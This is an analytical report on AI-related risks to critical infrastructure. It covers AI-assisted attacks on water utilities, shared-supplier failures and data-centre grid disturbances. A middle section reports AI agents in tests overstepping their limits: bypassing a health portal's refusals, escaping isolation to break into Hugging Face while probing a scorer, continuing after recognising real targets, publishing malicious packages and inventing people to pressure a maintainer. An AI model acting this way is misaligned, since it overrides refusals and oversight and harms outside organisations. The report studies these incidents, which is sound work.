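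The July wave began five days after that update. Attackers disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, and Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept working safely, according to Construction Dive. In Braham, Minnesota, an operator found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town restored the flow by manual control in a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). Water already in the tower kept the taps running in the meantime, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

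Officials told reporters that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible for a cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026).

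| Attacks | Physical effect | Is the use of AI established? |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | None known | Yes, from the attacker's own files |
| Latin American campaign, April to June 2026 | None reported | Probably, from an exposed server and some inference |
| Siemens controllers, reported August 2026 | None reported | Five agencies say so but give no evidence |
| Iran-linked attacks, spring 2026 | Disruption at some water systems | No |
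| July 2026 wave | Flooding, lost pressure and at least one stopped plant | No |
| Waterfall's 57 attacks, 2025 | Present in every case, by definition | The count does not cover it |

No row in the table shows both known physical damage and known use of AI. This is somewhat reassuring about past attacks, but less than it seems, because a controller with a changed password looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the script that changed it.

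### Does AI save attackers time and expertise?

Dragos thinks AI made the attacker at Monterrey faster rather than contributing new methods. It estimates that Claude built tools in hours that would traditionally take days or weeks. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos can observe the two days directly but has to estimate how long the same attacker would have taken without AI.

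No case report can measure how much AI adds. That would require the same attacker to attempt the same network with and without AI, or many similar attackers randomly assigned to use it or not, and a real intrusion happens only once. The Mexican campaign does contain something like a comparison, since Gambit found that the attacker had compromised several victims manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). But the attacker chose when to use AI. A simple comparison would understate AI's usefulness if he saved it for the harder networks, and overstate it if he turned to AI only after he had learned the work.

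Even saving a lot of time may not change the outcome. Suppose mapping a network takes an intruder ten days by hand and one day with AI, and the utility's staff have the same chance p of noticing the intruder each day. The probability that the intruder remains unnoticed for d days is then (1 − p)ᵈ.

| Invented daily chance that staff notice | Unnoticed for ten days | Unnoticed for one day |
|---|---|---|
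| 0.5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

At a utility that barely monitors its network, the intruder would almost certainly have succeeded without AI. The time AI saves changes the result much more at better-defended utilities. But an attacker who needs one day instead of ten can try ten utilities in the same time, so poorly monitored ones would still face more frequent attacks.

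The Monterrey intrusion is better evidence that AI reduces the expertise attackers need than that it saves them time. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had any prior interest in OT or meaningful knowledge of it, and the model supplied both the idea of targeting it and the first steps. A person could have found the same documentation by looking up the gateway's name, but would first have had to notice one unfamiliar server in a large network and wonder what it did. Without AI, this attacker might well have stolen the office data and left.

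Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers work on IT than on operational technology (OT). If AI routinely helps intruders in office networks find the control systems, many more people will be able to try to do harm.

The Monterrey intrusion is not evidence that attackers no longer need specialised OT knowledge, a claim that Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made to Cybersecurity Dive. The intruder never got past the login page, and so never needed to know which commands would break a particular machine. Kaspersky found that most attackers lack this knowledge. Laboratory tests suggest that the best models have some of it, but no published intrusion has yet shown an attacker using it.

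Waterfall's count of hacktivist attacks rose from one in 2024 to 11 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI is already replacing expertise on a large scale. We might expect such a change to bring more successful attacks by amateurs, and these hacktivists may not all be amateurs. Five of the 14 attacks by states and hacktivists were clearly linked to the war in Ukraine, and Ginter and colleagues say that the two kinds of attacker have become hard to tell apart. The hacktivists who opened floodgates at a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant used control systems exposed to the internet. Such crude attacks need little expertise, so AI has little to add to them.

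The fall in the total from 76 to 57 doesn't show that AI had no effect either. Ransomware cases alone fell by 22, from 45 to 23, and Ginter suggests that arrests, sanctions and the disappearance of a major criminal supplier may explain much of the drop. He expects the numbers to rise again. If they do, analysts will have to separate any effect of AI from the recovery of the ransomware business.

### Which cases become public

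Investigators can learn that an attacker used AI from the attacker's servers, from an AI company's records, or from traces on the victim's computers. Each source is more likely to reveal certain kinds of cases. Exposed servers reveal careless attackers, and Unit 42 describes the people who left their chat interface open as operationally immature. AI companies can see misuse of their own services but not of an open-weight model on the attacker's computer. Check Point Research notes that only Anthropic's own monitoring revealed the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Independent researchers disputed the disclosure, which included no technical traces they could look for elsewhere.

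A small number of confirmed cases is therefore compatible with very different amounts of actual use. Suppose attackers used AI in half of Waterfall's 57 attacks, and investigators could confirm it only by recovering the attackers' files, which they did in 5% of cases. They would confirm AI use in 1.4 attacks on average (57 × 0.5 × 0.05), with a 24% chance of confirming none. If attackers had used AI in only a tenth of the attacks, the chance of confirming none would be 75%. Finding no confirmed cases would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

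Commercial interests also affect which cases receive attention. A security company has much more reason to publish an intrusion involving AI than another one involving an old password. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before its findings appeared in the press, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Dragos, which sells OT network monitoring products, concludes that utilities need to monitor their OT networks. Waterfall recommends hardware-enforced separation, which it also sells. Anthropic told reporters that it had banned the accounts involved and that its latest model had tools to disrupt such misuse.

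These interests are a reason to discount the companies' more dramatic language, but the companies also report findings that don't serve those interests. Dragos says that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and Waterfall opened its report with a 25% fall in attacks. Peterson praises Waterfall for opening with the fall, but criticises the statement that state and hacktivist attacks had "doubled", since they rose from seven to 14.

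### Why old weaknesses still matter most

In the Siemens campaign, attackers used AI to write scripts, but the scripts relied on known flaws, exposed controllers and default login settings. In The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*, Braham's mayor said the attackers came in through two internet ports and hit everyone who used them. In December 2025, Russian attackers got into more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and disabled control equipment, in some cases through default accounts. Waterfall left that attack out of its count because the power stayed on.

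A simple calculation shows why these weaknesses matter whether or not the attacker uses AI:

successful attacks = attempts × share of plants with an open weakness × chance that the attacker can exploit it

As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 4% of plants have such a weakness, and attackers can exploit it a quarter of the time. Ten attacks succeed. If AI triples the number of attempts and doubles the attackers' chance of success, the total rises to 60. Operators cannot control either change, but if they reduce the share of weak plants from 4% to 0.5%, the total falls to seven or eight, fewer than before AI. Small utilities with few staff may struggle to make such an improvement.

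The calculation also assumes that attackers keep using known weaknesses. They have little reason to change while so many plants are exposed, and Ginter and colleagues warn that even states use the cheapest method that works. As operators fix these weaknesses, attackers may use AI to look for unknown flaws, which would make changing passwords less effective. At the Polish sites, attackers already had administrator rights on the firewalls, so a utility can't rely on its outer boundary alone.

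Dragos draws a similar lesson from Monterrey, that prevention without monitoring is increasingly inadequate. Yet a preventive measure, a password that was neither a default nor easy to guess, kept the attacker out of the OT. Monitoring would have been a useful second defence, because a large burst of failed logins is one of the easier signs of an attack to notice. A second login factor, which the Siemens advisory recommends for all remote access to OT, would also have been useful, because without one a single correct guess could have given the intruder access to the gateway.

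## Incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems without permission

At Monterrey a person chose the target and used AI models to attack it. In other cases in 2026, AI agents got into the systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of these agents were taking tests of their abilities.

### A search for health statistics

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia as part of an internal OpenAI test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The agent consulted a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened non-public files.

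An OpenAI spokesperson said the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal is separate from the rest of Medicare, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar. The prime minister said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI did not report it until 10 September.

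Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, which sets the case apart from most of the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July a much larger group of OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

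Both barriers failed, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet and were leaving messages for each other. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and kept access until 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but not into Modal's own systems.

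Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

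The investigators disagree about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI also names this as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the right flag by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

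Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". METR found that agents joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help their peers.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them Claude had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, and the earliest cases dated from April. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no such access.

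| Claude model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
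| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The package stayed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. Claude had not aimed it at the security company and did not know the company existed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

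Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real.

The accounts of cases at Google and Meta are secondhand. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026). The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest case was in April. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three are four of these, the fifth would be Meta's. Cross describes all five as escapes from test environments, which is wrong for Anthropic's cases because the way out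 was already open.

### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI, the UK institute that built the practice networks for attacks, had a similar surprise while running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the AI companies' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

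In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

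| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI also simulated the outside world in its later test of GPT-6 Astra. The test measured how often a model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they rely on. With OpenAI's cyber filters again switched off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in external tests Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without it.

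OpenAI describes Astra as the better behaved of the two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be right even though Sol had the lower score for completed attacks in the hacking challenge. Routine coding gives a model fewer reasons to attack anyone than a hacking challenge does. Completing an attack also requires skill as well as willingness, so Sol could have scored lower because it tried as often as Astra but failed more often.

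### Misconfigured tests, assigned goals and hostile intent

Anthropic's three incidents began with a misconfigured test in which Claude was told to attack a target and had a false belief about where it was. Clearer instructions and a closed connection would probably have prevented them. But the misconfiguration does not fully explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued after it had recognised a real company.

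The Medicare and Hugging Face agents bypassed controls that stood in the way of their assigned goals. AISI's case is mixed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that its agents did not break out of their test environment, because they had internet access by design. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. Yet agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

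None of the investigations found *hostile intent*, which would mean that an agent wanted to harm its victim. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. METR did not examine whether the OpenAI agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

A victim may suffer the same damage whether or not an agent intends harm. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through an internal software service that it stopped working. They were using the service for their tasks and had no reason to disrupt it. An agent that repeatedly queried an old server at a waterworks could cause an outage in the same way.

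### Did any agent reach critical infrastructure?

The Medicare portal comes closest to being critical infrastructure, but it does not qualify because the test is how much harm a disruption would do. The portal is a statistics website, and patients could still see a doctor if it went down. It would count if the test were ownership, because it belongs to a public health scheme.

Hugging Face and PyPI matter to infrastructure mainly as connection points, because many organisations install software from shared registries like these. At Hugging Face, the agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but Hugging Face never merged or released it. If an official release had included a harmful change, that change might have reached organisations that the agents had no information about.

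None of these accounts describes an agent entering operational technology. Anthropic identified the business of only one of the three victims in its account, the security company, so the other two could conceivably operate infrastructure. The public evidence therefore shows only the first part of a route to operational technology, in which an agent reaches a shared supplier or an office system. The laboratory tests suggest that some models could go on from there to operate equipment when told to, but whether an agent would do so during another task is a separate question.

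### Near-misses or products of unusual tests?

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but for luck or a safeguard. The malicious PyPI package fits this definition fairly well. It ran on whatever computers installed it during that hour, which could have included a utility contractor's laptop. A personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, by a participant in the METR investigation, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI uses the same term.

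One counterargument is that most users would never meet the conditions in these tests, where testers gave the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and removed safeguards. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes AISI itself as having accidentally attacked other companies, which puts the responsibility on the tester. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern", though they did show that the risk was real.

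This reply works well for Anthropic's cases and for much of what happened at AISI. It is weaker for the Medicare case, where the agent had an ordinary research question and received an ordinary refusal. That task was also part of an internal test, but an employee could easily give an agent a similar one.

An experiment also suggests that agents can start probing a real website without being given a hacking task. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the benchmark, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). They looked for administrators' credentials, and some posed as staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon,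 but Epoch could not confirm this.

Impossible tasks recur in these cases. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Telling an agent that it may stop and report failure might therefore prevent some intrusions with little effort. Utilities also set impossible tasks unintentionally, such as when a manager asks an agent for a deleted maintenance record. If the agent also has a password for the control network, its situation partly matches the test.

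The view that these incidents were near misses seems right about what can happen, but the incidents so far cannot show how often it will happen in ordinary work.

### The missing denominator

A rate needs a count of the occasions on which an intrusion could have occurred:

rate = runs in which an agent entered an outside system without permission ÷ comparable runs that someone checked

Anthropic found that agents entered outside systems without permission in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 cases in 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, counting attempts against outsiders as well as successful entries. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable because the runs took place under very different conditions. Comparable runs would have similar tasks, tools, internet access and safeguards.

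If companies ran agents ten million times a year and one intrusion in 1,000 hit a utility (both numbers are invented), an agent would enter a utility's systems about once every two years at Anthropic's rate and more than twice a day at AISI's. These figures are not forecasts, because neither rate describes ordinary use.

Anthropic's denominator may also be too large for its own tests, because it includes every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access. If the connection was actually open and the intended target out of reach in only 600 of those runs (another invented number), the rate in that situation would be 1%. The review also covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found a case like the Medicare one.

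It makes more sense to count the 700 attackers in the Hugging Face incident as one outbreak than as 700 independent cases, because they read each other's messages and recruited each other. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined once the attack began. It also makes sense to estimate separately how often outbreaks start and how large they grow.

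The number of incidents is uncertain too. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and most of the known victims did not raise the alarm themselves. Definitions also vary widely. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. As IBTimes UK notes, the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

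OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all major developers face such risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026). It has also begun a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material. Researchers with this access could still count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which victims and newspapers cannot do. To estimate the risk to a water utility, they would also need records of agents doing ordinary work with their safeguards on, including how often those agents encountered a locked system and stopped.

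## Outages and grid disturbances at shared connection points

A harmful change to a shared platform such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, could spread to many of the organisations that use it, whereas a harmful change at one waterworks mostly stays there.

Sharing a connection point also weakens the usual protection against breakdowns, which is to keep a spare. Suppose a town has two pumps, each out of action 1% of the time. If the pumps break down independently, both are out only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But if both pumps need the same gateway, and the gateway is out of action 1% of the time, the town has no working pump at least 1% of the time, and adding a third pump on the same gateway would not lower that minimum.

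### How trouble spreads at different connection points

| Connection point | How trouble spreads | What limits the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between IT and OT | An intruder who controls it can reach every device behind it, such as the fourteen in Booz Allen's laboratory | Connections that can read data but not send commands |
| Supplier's remote access | One stolen login opens the plants of many customers | Separate logins that each utility switches on only for a repair |
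| Software or model registry | Customers install the same bad file themselves | Trying each update on a test machine first |
| Cloud or AI provider | All customers lose the service, or get the same wrong answer, at once | Manual operation, or a second provider that shares nothing with the first |
| Grid connections of data centres | Many sites leave the grid together and upset its balance | Settings that keep sites connected through brief disturbances |

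According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a software marketplace distributed a tampered version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, as the official product in July 2025. An attacker had inserted malicious instructions into it. The extension had 964,000 installations, so the attack could have spread widely, and only a syntax error in the instructions kept them from running.

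### Ten utilities and one supplier

Sharing a supplier can change the chance that many failures happen together without changing the average number of failures, so engineers treat the two separately. Suppose ten water utilities each rely on an AI supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and each utility fails if, and only if, its supplier does. In one case, they use ten unrelated suppliers that fail independently. In the other, they share one supplier, so all ten utilities fail together.

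| Invented example | Ten unrelated suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

The average is the same in both cases. With a shared supplier, most years have no failures, but about once a century all ten towns lose their water together. The tiny figure for unrelated suppliers overstates the danger of all ten towns losing water at once, because it includes years in which the ten failures fall in different months.

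The shared supplier is worse if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the damage of one. They probably do, because a utility that fails alone can borrow crews, generators and water tankers from its nine neighbours, but not if they have all failed too. If one failure costs $1 million and ten together cost $50 million, the average loss is about $100,000 a year with unrelated suppliers and $500,000 with the shared one.

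However, the shared supplier may be more reliable, because a large cloud company can employ more specialists than a small town. If its chance of failing were 0.2% instead of 1%, its average loss would fall to $100,000 and the two arrangements would cost the same. A utility needs to know how much more reliable the shared service is, and whether the town could cope if its neighbours' systems had failed too.

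Sharing only part of the risk still leaves a large chance of joint failure. If half of each utility's 1% risk came from the shared supplier and half from its own equipment, the chance of all ten failing together would still be about 0.5%. Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent of each other. ARI points out that many AI products run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a handful of companies build, often from overlapping training data. The US standards institute NIST calls this an "algorithmic monoculture". Ten utilities with ten suppliers could still depend on one model, or on one cloud region, without knowing it.

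### What past outages can and cannot show

Researchers cannot shut down a cloud provider to see which hospitals stop working, so the closest substitute is to study accidental outages. They call an outage a natural experiment when it affects some organisations but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how well the organisations are run.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread outage by sending out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were switched off or offline during that time were unaffected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals postponed treatment, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some American emergency call centres lost service. The harm from an outage depends on what the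 failed computers do, so the number that fail can be a poor guide to it.

The faulty CrowdStrike file contained instructions for detecting attacks, not an AI model. The case is still useful for judging a shared AI supplier because it shows that recovering from a bad update can take much longer than stopping it. The company stopped the update in little more than an hour, but many computers could not stay running long enough to download the correction, and staff spent days repairing them by hand.

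CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed and noticed the problem, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases would help less with an update that makes a demand forecast slightly wrong. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a utility might need weeks to notice that its tanks are lower than they should be, and by then every customer could have the update.

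Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a different kind of failure on 20 October 2025. Two automatic processes interfered with each other and left the network address of an important database service in northern Virginia blank. AWS corrected the address in about three hours, but some of its other services took about 11 more hours to recover because they had depended on the database. Banks, messaging apps and government websites had trouble, including some in Britain whose users had no reason to think they relied on computers in Virginia.

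This failure shows how hard it is for an organisation to know what it depends on, but it involved ordinary automation, so it is not evidence that AI makes outages more likely. In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center and now works for a supply-chain risk company, argues that the possible extent of such failures is still poorly understood. He wants operators to test whether the failure of one component would spread.

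AI providers also have outages. In December 2024 OpenAI installed a monitoring tool that overloaded the company's systems and took ChatGPT and services for developers offline for about four hours. An outage like that matters to a water utility only if the utility can no longer work without the model. ARI argued in 2026 that much of the economy now depends on AI, but its paper cites no case in which an AI provider's outage interrupted an essential service. The CrowdStrike and AWS outages are therefore still better guides to how far such a failure might spread.

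### How six short faults disconnected 1,500 MW

Data centres are connection points in another sense, because the grid has to cope when many of them stop drawing power at once. On the evening of 10 July 2024, demand on the grid in Virginia fell by about 1,500 MW within about a minute and a half. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) reconstructs the event. NERC writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids.

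A device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as it should. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so the line was set to reconnect automatically. This fault was permanent, and every attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. Each short circuit briefly cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

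| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. The usual kind switches to batteries at once and returns to the grid when the voltage recovers. Another kind uses a spinning flywheel until a diesel engine starts, after which someone typically has to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

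Controls at some data centres also counted the dips. Typically, three within one minute switched a site to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it. The third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The data centres' own controls disconnected all of the 1,500 MW, and NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

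After the lightning device failed, the controls on both sides worked as their owners had set them. The number of reconnection attempts set for the line and the number of dips the data centres would tolerate were each sensible, but nobody had compared them. With only one reconnection attempt, there would have been two dips and the counters would not have reached three, but the utility would have had to accept longer interruptions after some temporary faults.

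Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in his own name in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, says so many sites reacted alike because builders had copied the same designs from one campus to the next. Each data centre looked independent because it had its own batteries and generators, but their common settings made them disconnect from the grid together, a common-mode failure that didn't involve a common supplier.

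### Why losing demand raises the frequency

The generators on a large grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. Power stations feed energy into the spinning rotors while customers draw it out. If customers suddenly draw less, the stations briefly keep feeding in the same amount, and the surplus makes the rotors spin faster.

The energy stored in a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so a small percentage increase in the energy raises the speed by half that percentage:

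rise in frequency ≈ 60 Hz × ½ × (surplus energy ÷ energy stored in the rotors)

Suppose all the rotors on a grid store 1.5 million megajoules (an invented figure). Losing 1,500 MW of demand leaves a surplus of 1,500 megajoules after one second, which is 0.1% of the stored energy. The frequency rises by 0.05%, or 0.03 Hz. It would rise by about as much again in the next second without automatic controls, which soon reduce the power stations' output. On a grid with a tenth of the stored energy, the same loss would raise the frequency by 0.3 Hz in the first second.

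Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, so the effect on frequency was small. It peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled at 60 Hz after about four minutes. Local voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators had to disconnect equipment that normally supports the voltage. NERC concluded that neither change had threatened reliability, but that larger losses of demand could. Reconnecting the data centres too quickly could also have caused the opposite imbalance, with demand exceeding supply.

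NERC recommended that grid planners obtain realistic models of how large customers react to disturbances and study how much demand one fault could remove. It also recommended that they consider data centres when deciding how lines reconnect, and agree limits on how fast large customers may return to the grid.

### Larger losses and stricter rules

The losses have since become larger. A fault in February 2025 led data centres in the Eastern Interconnection to drop 1,800 MW of load, according to a report in the trade publication Utility Dive on NERC's annual review. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, puts what is probably the same event at about 1,500 MW. It was one of two losses above 1,000 MW that year, and many others exceeded 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

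On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres dropped about 3,800 MW of load, the largest such loss in PJM's history. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW and pushed the voltage up. The high voltage then made more data centres disconnect, removing another 1,099 MW. The two figures add up to more than the reported total, so one of them may include sites that had already reconnected. The second wave is more worrying because the first group's protective disconnections caused it.

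PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows. In August, PJM said it had seen no significant effect on reliability. By November, it was calling the threats from such events serious in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, since a dangerous event may do no damage, but by then PJM was asking for new rules and had a reason to stress the danger.

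A rough calculation supports this concern. PJM Inside Lines reports about 10,000 MW of existing large computing sites in the region and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July loss equalled about 38% of the existing total. If one fault removed the same share of 40,000 MW, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW. The actual loss should be smaller if companies build the new sites further apart or give them more tolerant settings.

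NERC's other findings suggest that grid companies were not ready for this growth. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) describes a NERC review of 26 disturbances in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025. Cryptocurrency mines there could lose between 17% and 95% of their demand within milliseconds of an ordinary fault. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) reports that the grid companies it surveyed in 2025 generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. NERC issued that document in May as a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind and only the third ever, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

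The alert sets out seven actions, including better models, tests before a site opens, recorders that capture how the site reacts to a fault, and direct communication between site staff and grid operators. Grid companies had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing. Therefore, in July, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further work by 1 March 2027.

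NERC (2026) drafted three new standards, covering modelling and connection studies; operating data and communications; and coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that they had passed their final ballot by mid-October. According to PJM, this first set does not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. NERC expects to address that in 2027.

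PJM has proposed its own limits in the meantime. They would apply from 16 January 2027 to computing sites of 50 MW or more. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM believes the limits would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event. Both proposals went to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

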